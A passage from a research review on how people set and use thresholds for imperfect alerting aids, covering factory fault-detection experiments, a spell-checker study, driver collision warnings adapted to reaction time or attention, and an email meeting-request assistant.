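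Students also went against the cue on 5 to 10 per cent of products. They disobeyed red cues more often when faults were rare and green cues more often when faults were common. Botzer and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because the cue was the only evidence and the probabilities and costs were not extreme enough to justify ignoring it. Their reasoning holds for a well-set threshold but not for every setting a student could choose. At ln β = 0 with rare faults, only 60 per cent of red cues are correct. If a false alarm costs 120 and a miss 50, discarding a product is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 71 per cent, so a student with that setting should ignore red cues. Some of the disobedience may therefore have been a sensible response to a badly chosen threshold.

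Students in all three groups took about 17 seconds to choose a setting at the start of a batch and about 10 seconds by the end, so lack of effort doesn't explain the differences between groups. Those who saw either kind of probability tried more settings at the start of each batch, as one would expect, since only they learned anything from trying. Practice helped a little, but students had very little of it, with only ten products between adjustments and 40 per batch.

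### Sluggish beta

People tend to shift a threshold too little, a pattern called sluggish beta after the symbol for the likelihood ratio. They set the threshold too low when the best one is high, and too high when the best one is low. The pattern is long established, but most of the evidence comes from tasks in which people never see a threshold. They only say whether an event is present, and the experimenter infers their threshold from their hits and false alarms.

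People may therefore know roughly where the threshold should be but fail to apply it consistently. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compares a task in which observers chose between two categories with one in which they placed the decision criterion themselves. The categories were generated in the same way in both tasks. Observers were too conservative in both, but significantly less so when they placed the criterion themselves.

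If people misjudged how often each category occurred or how the measurements were distributed, they should have been about equally conservative in both tasks. A habit such as probability matching could explain the difference. Someone who matches probabilities and thinks a product has a 70 per cent chance of being faulty will call such products faulty 70 per cent of the time, although always saying "faulty" would be right more often. Setting a threshold on a machine prevents this, because the machine applies the threshold the same way every time. This is an advantage of user-set thresholds, but some of the bias remains.

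*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* confirms the bias in larger samples, with about 200 people in each of five conditions. Expectations, rewards or confidence ratings called for a shifted criterion. People shifted it in every condition, but by less than would have earned them the most.

Misjudged frequencies can't be the cause in Botzer and colleagues' experiment, because the screen showed the fault probability. The students still had to translate that probability into a position on the bar, and the predictive values seem to have helped them do this.

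### Why predictive values helped with fault rates but not with costs

Suppose a student starts at the neutral setting, ln β = 0. When 15 per cent of products are faulty, the predictive-values display shows that red cues are right 60 per cent of the time and green cues 98 per cent. When 85 per cent are faulty, the two figures swap. In both cases, one figure looks poor, and the student can improve it by moving the threshold in the correct direction. But if only the costs change, the figures don't, and the student has to work out from the costs alone that the threshold should move.

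Diagnostic values don't change with the fault probability. At the neutral setting, students see 89 per cent for both hits and correct rejections, whether faults are rare or common. The setting therefore looks fine in both cases, and students who saw diagnostic values stayed close to it.

Botzer and colleagues propose that students in both groups followed a simple rule of getting one of the two displayed probabilities to about 95 per cent and keeping the other above about 80. The settings fit this rule well. With rare faults, students who saw predictive values chose an average ln β of 1.72 when misses were costly and 1.92 when false alarms were. Both settings make green cues 95 per cent correct, and they make red cues 82 and 84 per cent correct respectively. Both are also close to 1.73, the setting that produces the most correct decisions regardless of cost. These students therefore looked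 as if they were deliberately ignoring costs, but they may just have been aiming for high percentages.

The rule fails when a good threshold gives only a mediocre percentage of correct cues. When faults are rare and misses are serious, only 72 per cent of red cues are correct at the best setting. Students apparently found it hard to accept that the best setting could produce so many false alarms.

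This rule calls for caution, partly because Botzer and colleagues derived it from the same data it explains, with the help of what students in their second experiment said about their strategies. In addition, all the students had taken statistics courses, where 95 per cent is the conventional level of confidence. None mentioned that convention, but people without such training may aim for different figures.

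### Changing the fault rate or the costs by the same amount

The second experiment tested more directly whether people respond equally well to probabilities and penalties. Fifty-seven students did the same factory task. In the basic combination, 30 per cent of products were faulty and the penalty for a false alarm was 2.4 times that for a miss. Botzer and colleagues changed either the fault probability (to 85 per cent) or the penalties (to 9 points for a false alarm and 50 for a miss). They chose changes that called for the same new threshold, so somebody who responded equally well to both would move the threshold equally far each time. The order of the combinations varied between students.

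| ln β chosen | Basic combination | More faults, same costs | Same faults, costlier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting | 1.72 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Predictive values shown | 1.30 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| Diagnostic values shown | 0.51 | −0.34 | −0.41 |

Students who saw predictive values lowered the threshold by 2.9 when the fault probability changed, slightly more than the ideal 2.6. When the costs changed, they lowered it by only 0.9. Students who saw diagnostic values shifted the threshold by about 0.9 in both cases. Students who saw neither also responded about equally to the two changes and, like those who saw diagnostic values, adjusted too little.

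Predictive values therefore seem to correct sluggish beta for probabilities but not for costs. This time, though, the students who saw them took some account of costs. Botzer and colleagues suggest that students were more willing to accept a green cue that was right less than 95 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of products were faulty, a less extreme rate than 15 or 85 per cent.

Students lost 7.48 points per product with predictive values, 9.5 with diagnostic values and 12.76 with neither. The best fixed decision for each combination, with no aid, would have lost about 13.1, so students who saw only the fault probability and the costs again gained almost nothing from the aid. Both displays improved scores significantly, and the difference between them was again not significant.

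Part of the improvement came from how often students followed the cue rather than where they set its threshold. They followed it 97 per cent of the time with predictive values, 95 per cent with diagnostic values and 92 per cent with neither. The difference between 97 and 92 per cent was significant.

### What a display should tell the user

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, provide separate evidence that the type of information matters. In their experiment, 60 participants used a joystick to keep simulated drones level while searching the drones' photographs for a person. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. An imperfect detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a threat. Each participant saw the detector's predictive values, its overall chance of being right, or its hit and correct-rejection rates.

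People who saw the predictive values or the overall chance that the detector was right depended on it more appropriately and scored higher than people who saw hit and correct-rejection rates. Du and colleagues had expected this, because users can see from a predictive value how far to believe an alert, but have to combine a hit rate with the base rate to work that out, which most people do badly. The researchers advise designers not to present hit and correct-rejection rates directly.

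Their advice is for people deciding whether to believe an alert, though, and the participants couldn't change the threshold. The case against diagnostic values is weaker when users are choosing a threshold. Users then need to know how many extra hits a lower setting gives for each extra false alarm, and they have to work this out from either kind of display.

Du and colleagues report that earlier studies of showing people an aid's accuracy had mixed results. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that participants' trust and reliance improved when they were told the positive predictive value of an aid that distinguished friendly soldiers from others. Fletcher and colleagues found that showing the probability that a simulated sonar return was a target didn't make people better at telling targets from noise. Displaying probabilities evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions, even when users have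 nothing to adjust.

Showing predictive values to users who are choosing a threshold might do serious harm when the events are rare. Botzer and colleagues point out that if fewer than one product in a thousand is faulty, a user who insists that 80 per cent of alerts be correct will set an extremely high threshold and detect very few faults. With their alerting aid and a fault rate of exactly one in a thousand, that user would catch only about 4 per cent of the faults. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the best setting catches 89 per cent of the faults, and more than 99 per cent of its alerts are false.

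Botzer and colleagues did not test such low rates, so this is a prediction from their proposed rule. Many medical and driving alerts concern events at least this rare, so the prediction is a good reason to test the display that succeeded in the factory task before using it for those alerts. Botzer and colleagues limit their recommendation to cases where the base rate is not very low and the best threshold depends mainly on probabilities.

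Users might choose better settings if the display showed the expected number of each type of error. For the batch with rare faults and costly misses, it could show that, per 1,000 products, the best setting ships 27 faulty products and discards 47 good ones, while the average setting chosen with predictive values ships 43 and discards 22. Users could then compare 16 more faulty products shipped, at 120 points each, with 25 fewer good products discarded, at 50 points each. The display could also show the total expected loss. In work that Botzer and colleagues cite, people derived predictive values more accurately from such counts than from probabilities, but neither of Botzer and colleagues' own experiments included a display of counts or losses.

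A machine that can calculate the expected loss for every setting can also pick the setting with the smallest loss. Botzer and colleagues recommend setting thresholds automatically from a mathematical model whenever possible, and leaving them to users only when it isn't. This recommendation is easiest to defend when somebody can state the costs as precisely as in their factory experiment. Where costs differ between users and situations, users could state the costs and let the machine calculate the threshold. The students needed the most help with turning probabilities and costs into a setting, which a computer does easily.

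### Trust and continued use

Botzer and colleagues didn't measure trust in the factory experiments. The experiments also provide little information about disuse, because the students had no other evidence about the products and would have had to guess if they ignored the cue. A radiologist or driver who gets tired of an alert can still look for themselves.

Other evidence can also make a bad setting less harmful, because users can catch some of the aid's misses and reject some of its false alarms. In *Mental effort in binary categorization aided by binary cues* (2013), participants judged whether items were faulty by looking at patterns of light and dark areas, with or without a cue. They reported less effort when they had a highly valid cue, but not when they had one of medium validity. They didn't rely more on the cue when the task was harder. In such a task, an aid can save effort as well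 as improve accuracy, and a score based only on errors doesn't measure the saved effort.

*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) compared a warning system whose threshold users could choose with one that had a fixed low threshold, the usual choice for avoiding misses. In a simulated computer-security task, participants who could choose the threshold reported higher trust and acceptance and lower workload, complied with more of the alarms, and performed better. This is the most favourable laboratory result for user-set thresholds, and unlike most of the research, the study measured trust, compliance and performance together.

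The benefit in this experiment may have come from fewer false alarms rather than from having a choice. Participants generally preferred high thresholds, so most of those who could choose probably had fewer false alarms than the comparison group, and that alone would be expected to increase trust and compliance. To isolate the effect of choosing, an experimenter could give each member of a comparison group the threshold that another participant had chosen. If the two groups then trusted the system equally, a better fixed threshold would be enough to increase trust, and users wouldn't need to adjust it.

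Botzer and colleagues describe a study of forecasting software in which Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002) let some users change the information display and the forecasting model. These users were more satisfied with the system, whether or not they chose well, but their forecasts were no better overall because some picked inferior models. Those who picked accurate models did significantly better than people who received information from identical models but couldn't change anything. People may therefore make better use of advice from a system they have configured themselves, although those who choose good models may simply be better forecasters.

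Wiczorek and Zirk also asked whether personality affects the choice of threshold. Of the traits they measured, only willingness to take financial risks had an effect, with more willing participants choosing higher thresholds. This may be a legitimate preference for people protecting their own computers, but it is harder to justify letting an employee's taste for risk determine how many attacks on the company's network go unnoticed. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend letting users choose thresholds for less safety-related uses, such as computer security, as an alternative to the usual practice of setting thresholds low to be safe.

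Outside the laboratory, users would also have to notice when the best threshold changes. The German research funder DFG supported a project from 2017 to 2019 on alarms that warn older pedestrians of approaching cars, including alarms with an adaptable threshold. According to the project description, changes in traffic alter the base rate of dangerous events, which makes it harder for people to adjust their behaviour to the alarm. The students in the factory experiment could read each new fault probability on the screen, but they still moved the threshold too little unless they also saw predictive values. A pedestrian walking from a quiet street to a busy one would have to estimate the change while deciding whether to cross.

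## Experiments that fit the threshold to the user

If users struggle to find the right threshold, somebody else can fit one to them. This is worth doing only if measuring a user predicts which threshold suits that user, and if matched thresholds work better than the best single threshold for everyone. Experimenters have studied the first condition much more than the second.

### Strong and weak spellers

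Gadala and colleagues had found plausible arguments for giving the more sensitive aid to novices and for giving it to experts, so they tested whether ability matters at all. Forty-seven people, most of them students, corrected the spelling in four passages of about 650 words with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspect words in red but suggested no corrections. Each participant edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting, and one of each with a less sensitive setting. Participants knew that the checker made mistakes, and the experimenters presented the two settings as different products.

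Within each kind of passage, both settings made the same total number of errors, so only the mix of misses and false alarms differed. (The predictive values below follow from the counts of highlighted words.)

| Passage and setting | Misspelled words | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sensitive | 13 | 0 | 9 | 59% |
| Easy, less sensitive | 13 | 6 | 3 | 70% |
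| Difficult, sensitive | 17 | 0 | 12 | 59% |
| Difficult, less sensitive | 17 | 7 | 5 | 67% |

On easy passages, the 22 better editors left 30 per cent fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the less sensitive one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

Gadala and colleagues suggest that some words in the difficult passages were so hard that even good spellers didn't know how to correct them, whether or not the checker highlighted them. This is plausible because the checker offered no corrections, so an alert helped only people who could work out the right spelling themselves. Even with the sensitive setting, which highlighted every misspelling, participants left an average of 6.8 errors in an easy passage. A checker that also suggested the right word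 might have helped weak spellers much more, so the pattern may not hold for other aids.

The evidence that ability matters is also weaker than the 30 per cent figure suggests. Gadala and colleagues tested the interaction between ability and setting eight times, using two levels of difficulty, two measures of ability and two ways of scoring errors. Only one test was significant (p = 0.040). Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time. These tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a single p-value of 0.04 is still weak evidence.

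That test also had a problem with how it measured ability. It used the total number of errors a person left in all four passages, which includes the errors the test was trying to explain. If scores were more erratic with the sensitive setting, people who happened to do badly with it would have a high total and count as weak editors, and people who happened to do well would count as strong ones. Strong editors would then seem to benefit from the sensitive setting even if it suited everyone equally. Scores on easy passages did vary more with the sensitive setting (a standard deviation of 3.1, against 2.6). When Gadala and colleagues measured ability separately, by dictating 30 words, the same interaction was not significant (p = 0.098).

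There is better evidence that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together. Three of the four tests of this were significant, including both that used the dictation scores, and the fourth was just short of significance (p = 0.052). But only 55 per cent of participants spoke English as their first language, and they did better at the dictation, so an employer who fitted a threshold to that score would partly be fitting it to the user's first language.

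Gadala and colleagues didn't test whether fitted settings would have beaten a single setting for everybody, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The better editors left about 28 errors over the four passages. If these were spread across easy and difficult passages in the same proportion as everyone else's, the better editors left about 6 errors in an easy passage with the less sensitive setting and nearly 2 fewer with the sensitive one. Across all participants, the sensitive setting reduced errors in an easy passage by only 0.68, which implies that the weaker editors each left about a third of an error more with it. Giving the weaker editors the less sensitive setting would therefore have reduced the average number of errors on easy passages by less than 3 per cent, compared with giving everyone the sensitive setting. On difficult passages, the sensitive setting was better for weak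 editors and no worse for strong ones, so fitting the setting to the user would have gained nothing.

On this estimate, most of the benefit came from using the sensitive setting, and choosing which users got it would have added very little. The experiment does show that a badly chosen setting can harm skilled users, which is how Gadala and colleagues interpret the 30 per cent difference. They also point out that they hadn't tailored either setting to these users, so tailoring might achieve more.

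At the end, 35 participants said which of the two "products" they preferred. They weren't significantly more likely to choose the one with which they had done better (p = 0.23). Good spellers were no better at choosing than poor ones, nor were people for whom the setting had made a large difference. About 24 of the 35 would have had to choose correctly for the result to be distinguishable from guessing, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to choose. The participants also received no feedback on their performance. Still, if users could easily feel which setting helped them, the result should have been clearer.

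Participants also rated their trust in each product, but Gadala and colleagues report no results for trust. Their experiment therefore provides evidence on whether fitting the threshold improves decisions, but not on whether it keeps people using the aid.

### Collision warnings fitted to reaction time

*Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system* (Jamson, Lai and Carsten, 2008) measured both safety and trust. Forty-five drivers in a University of Leeds simulator drove without a warning, with a fixed warning and with one fitted to their own reaction time. The paper calls the last system adaptive, but it measured each driver once and then kept the same setting, so this report classes its threshold as fitted.

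Both systems sounded an alarm when the distance to the car in front fell below

warning distance = v₁T + v₁²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂)

Here v₁ is the driver's speed, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, and T is the driver's assumed reaction time. The decelerations, a₁ and a₂, were both set at 5 metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the driver covers before braking, the second is the driver's braking distance, and the third is the braking distance of the car in front. If both cars brake as assumed, the driver stops just short of a collision.

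The fixed system used a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for everyone. For the fitted system, Jamson and colleagues had each driver follow a car that braked six times, and used that driver's average reaction time. The mean across the sample was 0.967 seconds. When both cars are travelling at the same speed, the braking distances cancel out, so the warning distance is the speed multiplied by the reaction time. At 50 miles an hour (22.35 metres per second), that is 33.5 metres for the fixed system and 21.6 metres for the fitted system with an average driver. If the car in front has slowed to 40 miles an hour, both distances grow by 18 metres, so the difference is still 12 metres.

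Each of the three drives was 35 kilometres long. Jamson and colleagues asked the drivers to follow the car in front as closely as they felt comfortable, as if in a great hurry. The lead car braked sharply six times on each drive. Near the end it left the road, and then a parked car pulled out unexpectedly while oncoming traffic kept the driver from swerving around it. The drivers did not know which warning system they were using.

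Both systems made driving safer in the surprise event. Drivers braked sooner with either system than without a warning, and how soon they braked didn't differ significantly between the two systems (p = 0.23). The smallest gap to the other car, measured as the time needed to cover it, was 1.11 seconds without a warning, 1.66 seconds with the fixed system and 1.45 seconds with the fitted one. The difference between the two systems was not significant here either. This doesn't establish that they are equally safe, because each drive had only one surprise, and a smaller gap would be expected if the fitted warning usually came later.

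One performance result favours the fitted system. Drivers who normally kept a short distance braked sooner with the fixed warning than with none, and sooner still with the fitted one. Those who kept a longer distance reacted about equally fast in all three conditions. Close followers may have taken the fitted alarms more seriously because they heard fewer unnecessary ones. Despite the faster braking, the minimum gap was no larger overall with the fitted system.

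Opinions of the two systems differed more than performance did. Drivers felt that both systems gave alarms too often and too early, but they had significantly fewer complaints about the fitted one. They also thought it did more for safety (p = 0.012). Overall acceptance and mental effort did not differ significantly between the systems.

The preference for the fitted system came mainly from two types of driver. Sensation seekers, people who enjoy intense experiences and accept risks to get them, were more satisfied with the fitted system than with the fixed one and rated it higher for trust, reliability and dependability. Drivers who scored low on sensation seeking saw little difference. Drivers with fast reactions also preferred the fitted system, while slower drivers hardly distinguished between the two. Jamson and colleagues state in their abstract that drivers who follow other cars closely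 preferred the fitted system too, but their reported results establish only that these drivers liked both systems less than other drivers did.

### Fitted warnings or merely later ones?

Jamson and colleagues conclude that drivers will accept a fitted warning more readily and therefore use it more. Their data are equally compatible with a simpler explanation, that drivers prefer later warnings. The fixed system assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, more than half a second longer than the drivers' average, so fitting would have meant a later warning for nearly all of them. Only those slower than 1.5 seconds would have received an earlier one, and there can't have been many in the sample.

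Fitting the alarm to each driver would have greatly changed how often drivers heard it. At a steady speed, the fixed system sounds whenever a driver follows by less than 1.5 seconds, even if nothing is wrong. A driver with a 0.9-second reaction time who likes to stay 1.2 seconds behind the car in front would set off the fixed alarm constantly, but the fitted alarm only when something changed. The experimenters had told everyone to hurry and follow closely, so the fixed system was bound to be annoying.

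The preferences of fast reactors also fit this explanation, because their alarms were delayed the most. If fitting the alarm to the user mattered in itself, slow reactors should also benefit, but this experiment gave little opportunity to see that. Most slow reactors also got later warnings than before, though the delay was smaller.

A better comparison would be with a fixed system set to a reaction time of 0.967 seconds for everyone. At 50 miles an hour, a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds would then get the fitted alarm 6 metres later than the fixed one, and a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds would get it 5 metres earlier. If both still preferred the fitted system, it couldn't be because its alarms came later. Jamson and colleagues didn't include this condition, so their results don't show whether measuring each driver was worthwhile.

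According to their description of the training, Jamson and colleagues measured reaction time from when the driver released the accelerator to when they pressed the brake. This leaves out the time it takes to notice that the car in front is slowing down. In the main drives, they timed drivers from the moment the brake lights came on. A threshold based on the shorter interval leaves no margin for a driver who is looking elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that some people could see later warnings as a less safe design, and that the system depends on drivers staying as quick as they were when it measured them. They suggest that a real car could track changes in the driver's state by continually updating the measurement from its radar and engine data.

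In the simulation, road signs and cars in other lanes never set off false alarms. Such alarms would have made both systems worse and might have reduced the advantage of the fitted one. The higher trust among sensation seekers is encouraging, since Jamson and colleagues expected them to be both at greater risk and harder to please. But drivers couldn't switch either system off, so the study couldn't test whether this trust would stop sensation seekers from turning off the warning.

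### Warnings that follow the driver's attention

A driver's reaction time is fairly stable, but the same driver can react quickly while watching the road and very slowly while typing an address into a navigation system. Smith, Witt and Bakowski (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 15)*, note that distracted drivers in simulators often took more than 3 seconds to brake when the car in front stopped unexpectedly. A warning that always allowed for such slow reactions would go off constantly. Their report summarizes SAVE-IT, a five-year American research programme led by the car-parts supplier Delphi. The programme tried to avoid these constant warnings with an adaptive threshold.

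A camera on the steering column detected whether the driver's head was turned away from the road. The ordinary collision warning was timed for a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react. The adaptive warning used a reaction time of 0.5 seconds while the driver faced forward, so the alarm came very late and often not at all. When the driver turned away, the reaction time used jumped to 1.5 seconds, then rose steadily to 3.5 seconds once the driver had been facing away for 2 seconds. A second system warned drivers who strayed over a lane marking, but only if they had been facing away for about 2 seconds.

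The adaptive system can use the direction of the driver's head to better estimate whether the driver has already seen a danger. This kind of adaptation could therefore remove nuisance alerts without waiting for the user to dismiss them. The adaptive system is no better than the fixed one at detecting a dangerous approach, because head direction provides no information about the car in front.

Adapting warnings to a driver's attention relies on the assumption that attentive drivers gain nothing from a warning. In a SAVE-IT simulator experiment, warnings clearly helped distracted drivers and did little for attentive ones. In another experiment, distracted drivers who heard the alarm 1 second earlier braked 0.85 seconds earlier (p < 0.01). Two of the ten drivers with the ordinary timing crashed and none of those with the early alarm did, though with so few drivers this difference could easily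 be due to chance. In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance who would be distracted and which warning they would get, so the results support the principle of adapting to attention but don't test how well a camera can detect it.

In *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*, LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008) tested the complete system on a track. They had 26 drivers enter addresses into a navigation system while following a lightweight trailer built to look like a car. The vehicle towing the trailer then braked without warning. Each driver did this once with the adaptive system and once with the fixed one. In 25 of the 52 trials, the driver braked before the alarm or was already looking up when it sounded. In the other 27, drivers with the adaptive system braked about 0.9 seconds sooner after the trailer began to slow (p < 0.05).

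Smith and colleagues present this as evidence that the system gives inattentive drivers more time. LeBlanc and colleagues, who ran the trials, call it a weak indication. The 27 trials were not a random selection, because they depended on where the driver happened to be looking. Seventeen used the fixed system and only 10 the adaptive one. Only seven drivers were surprised with both systems, and among them the difference was not significant (p = 0.115). How hard drivers needed to brake to avoid a collision didn't differ significantly in any comparison. The more cautious reading seems right, although the simulator result makes a benefit likely when the camera correctly detects that a driver has looked away.

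The effect on the number of alerts is much clearer. The researchers tested the systems on public roads in Indiana and Michigan, and every driver covered about half the distance in each mode.

| System and place | Alerts per 100 miles, fixed | Alerts per 100 miles, adaptive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning, Indiana | 7.5 | 2.2 | about 70% |
| Collision warning, Michigan | 6.0 | 2.4 | 60% |
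| Lane warning, Indiana | 7.8 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Lane warning, Michigan | 9.0 | 1.0 | 88% |

In Michigan, LeBlanc and colleagues also identified 71 collision alerts that the fixed system would have given during the adaptive drives. The adaptive system suppressed 53 of them, gave the other 18 (11 of them later than the fixed system would have) and added 5 of its own. The researchers reviewed the videos and judged that the driver was attentive in all 53 suppressed cases. The 5 added alerts all went to drivers who were checking mirrors or windows before changing lanes, and in 4 of these cases the camera had missed a quick glance at the road. Most of the remaining lane alerts also resulted from errors in tracking the driver's head.

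This comparison has the same problem as Jamson and colleagues'. The SAVE-IT team had tuned the fixed collision warning to sound earlier than most commercial systems, so that people would experience enough alerts during a short drive. A later fixed warning would also have produced far fewer alerts. In an earlier American field trial, a fixed system gave 0.6 alerts per 100 miles for vehicles that it had detected moving, a quarter of the adaptive system's rate in Michigan. The roads and cars were different, but the trial still shows that a low alert rate doesn't require a camera.

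The types of alert that were cut don't settle the matter either. The adaptive system cut alerts about cars that stayed in the same lane by 22 per cent, and those involving a lane change or turn by 77 per cent. The larger cut may reflect later warnings rather than good judgement about which alerts are a nuisance, because a car that is turning off will often be gone before a late warning sounds, whichever way the driver is facing. The adaptive system's distinctive advantage is that it can warn a distracted driver earlier while staying quiet for an attentive one. To measure that advantage on the road, researchers would need to compare the adaptive system with a fixed one that gives equally few alerts.

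### Did drivers like having fewer alerts?

In Indiana, 10 of the 14 drivers who tried the collision warnings preferred the adaptive version, as did 12 of the 14 who tried the lane warnings. The most common reason was that it gave fewer alerts. All the drivers worked for Delphi, which was developing the system, but none worked on related projects.

The 12 drivers in Michigan were members of the public. One didn't complete the adaptive drive, and the other 11 had no clear preference as a group. Six wanted both versions available in their car, two chose the adaptive one, two chose the fixed one, and one gave another answer. The Indiana drivers hadn't been able to ask for both, which may explain part of the difference. Michigan drivers also had to get used to collision and lane warnings at the same time, which Smith and colleagues think may have overwhelmed them.

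After the Michigan road drives, drivers' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the adaptive and fixed collision warnings. Smith and colleagues report that drivers on the road wanted the adaptive version in their next car significantly more than the fixed one. In their own account, LeBlanc and colleagues report that significant difference only on the test track, where the experimenters had just demonstrated the adaptive version's advantages, and not on the road.

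The strongest road result in favour of the adaptive version was lower annoyance with the lane warnings. Drivers' average annoyance at unnecessary alerts was 2.25 with the fixed version, slightly above "mild", and 1.09 with the adaptive version, close to "none" (p < 0.01). However, the scale included a zero for people who had received no warnings, and six of the 11 drivers got no lane alerts during the adaptive drive. If all six chose zero, the other five must have averaged 2.4, which is no better than the fixed version. The adaptive system would then have reduced annoyance by giving some drivers no alerts, without making the remaining alerts less annoying.

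Drivers rated the fixed lane warning as giving appropriate alerts significantly more often than the adaptive one (4.25 against 2.36). The adaptive warning's lower rating may reflect a lack of alerts rather than inappropriate ones, since drivers who heard no alerts couldn't have heard any appropriate ones. A driver who hears nothing for two hours may like the quiet but can't tell whether the system would work when needed.

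Two hours is also too short to learn whether people would leave a warning on for years. In the SAVE-IT road studies, as in the Leeds experiment, researchers chose to have the system on during the trial and asked drivers how they felt about it.

### When the adaptation gets it wrong

An adaptive warning, unlike a fixed one, can withhold an alert because it wrongly classifies the driver as attentive. Drivers can face the road while daydreaming or falling asleep. SAVE-IT measured only head direction, and the team left drowsiness outside the programme's scope. LeBlanc and colleagues recommend adding a separate drowsiness detector, because a lane warning that is suppressed whenever the driver faces forward would otherwise not alert someone who is nodding off.

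The researchers checked recordings from earlier field trials for useful alerts that the adaptive system might have delayed. They examined 236 lane warnings, and none seemed to have been needed. Drivers had faced forward at some point in the 2 seconds before each warning, so a perfect version of the system would have suppressed them all.

The collision warnings raised more concern. LeBlanc and colleagues examined 30 alerts that analysts had judged potentially useful. The adaptive system would probably have delayed 16 of them and given only one earlier, and its effect on the other 13 was unclear. Of the 8 alerts that seemed most valuable on a second viewing, it might have delayed 4 because the driver had faced forward shortly beforehand.

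Probably none of the 30 situations would have ended in a collision, because the recordings covered about eight years' worth of ordinary driving and a typical driver runs into the back of another car once in 117 years. The delay was also measured against SAVE-IT's fixed warning, which is unusually early. But the finding weakens the claim that drivers who look attentive never need an alert. It also limits what can be concluded from the review of the 53 suppressed alerts in Michigan, because a sample of 53 ordinary moments on the road is very unlikely to include one in which the missing alert would have mattered.

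LeBlanc and colleagues expect that a commercial system would give its standard alert fairly late, and an earlier one when the driver looks away. If the camera failed to detect that the driver was looking away, the driver would still get the standard alert. This seems better than delaying alerts for drivers who appear attentive, provided that people don't drive differently because they expect the earlier alert.

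For her doctoral dissertation, *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance*, Reinmüller (2019) ran three studies of warnings that changed their timing or form, such as by adding a sound, when the driver was distracted. Drivers generally accepted these warnings, which had the potential to make up for some of the effects of distraction. But when drivers knew how the system worked, they came to depend on it, and their performance and safety clearly suffered when it failed to give the stronger warning they expected.

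In her third study, Reinmüller used a system that detected distraction in real time, and looked for riskier driving and more attention to other tasks. She concludes that merely expecting to use an adaptive warning can make people drive worse. Earlier alerts may therefore help distracted drivers less if expecting those alerts makes them more willing to be distracted.

This is a problem of reliance rather than compliance. Silence from an ordinary warning system means the same thing wherever the driver is looking, but an adaptive system is most sensitive when the driver looks away, so its silence is more reassuring then. A driver who understands this has a reason to trust the system most when they are not checking the road themselves. If the camera then fails to detect that they have looked away, the system stays less sensitive while the driver is not watching the road.

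Manufacturers can hardly prevent dependence by hiding how a warning works, because drivers use it every day. Jamson and colleagues kept drivers from knowing which system they had, to get unbiased ratings, and so would not have detected the dependence that Reinmüller found in drivers who knew. Leaving people to guess also causes difficulties. During SAVE-IT's early road tests, drivers did not tolerate elaborate rules with hidden assumptions well, and Smith and colleagues replaced them with simpler ones that people could follow. A driver who doesn't know that facing forward delays the alarm may also think the system is broken when it stays silent.

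Drivers therefore need to know what the system is supposed to do and when it might misjudge them. "The alarm comes earlier when you look away" is accurate but encourages people to look away. The explanation would be more useful if it added that the camera follows the head and not the eyes, can miss quick movements, and can't detect whether someone who faces the road is paying attention. An experiment could test whether this reduces dependence by comparing it with a simple description of the benefits, and then making the adaptation fail.

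## Experiments on control over the errors of software assistants

People might accept an adjustable aid more readily just because they like having control over it, even if their adjustments don't make it more accurate. Wiczorek and Zirk's participants trusted a warning system more when they could choose its threshold, but they probably also had fewer false alarms, so the extra trust could have come from either the control or the reduction in false alarms. Researchers who study software assistants can separate these effects by offering a control that does nothing, or one whose effect on accuracy they can measure.

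### An assistant that finds meeting requests

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an imitation of the Outlook e-mail program with an assistant that highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting. Clicking on a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar, with the date and time already filled in. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the details by hand. If it highlighted a sentence that wasn't a request, such as a remark about yesterday's meeting, the user could ignore it.

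In early tests, people expected such an assistant to be right about 75 per cent of the time. Kocielnik and colleagues set its accuracy to 50 per cent so that it would disappoint most participants. They made one version whose errors were mostly false alarms and another whose errors were mostly missed requests, and each participant used one version to deal with 20 e-mails.

| Version | Meeting requests | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
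|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to avoid misses | 7 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 38% |
| Tuned to avoid false alarms | 13 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 71% |

Of the 400 people recruited online, 325 passed the attention checks. On 7-point scales, they rated whether they would use the assistant, whether they would recommend it, and whether it was helpful, made them more productive or annoyed them. The study measured acceptance as the average of these five ratings, with the annoyance rating reversed.

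Kocielnik and colleagues found higher acceptance for the version with few misses than for the version with few false alarms (5.65 against 5.12). Participants also rated its accuracy 13 percentage points higher, although both versions were right equally often. The researchers had expected the opposite preference, which they describe as the general belief among practitioners. They suggest that people minded false alarms less because ignoring a highlight is easier than scheduling a meeting by hand.

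That explanation is plausible, but the two groups seem to have differed in more than the threshold. Moving a threshold doesn't change how many people ask for a meeting, yet the counts in the table imply that the groups received different e-mails. Participants with few false alarms had 13 requests to deal with instead of 7, and had to schedule 8 of them without help instead of 2. The extra work alone could have lowered their opinion of the assistant. Both versions were also barely better than guessing (a d′ of about 0.27), so the result may not apply to an assistant accurate enough to be worth using.

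### A slider that apparently changed nothing

Before the task, some participants saw a slider that ran from fewer to more detections. A warning at the low end said that the assistant might miss some requests, and one at the high end said that it might highlight some sentences that were not requests. Others saw a gauge showing that the assistant was 50 per cent accurate, or a few examples of how it classified sentences. Some saw a combination of these, and a baseline group went straight to the task.

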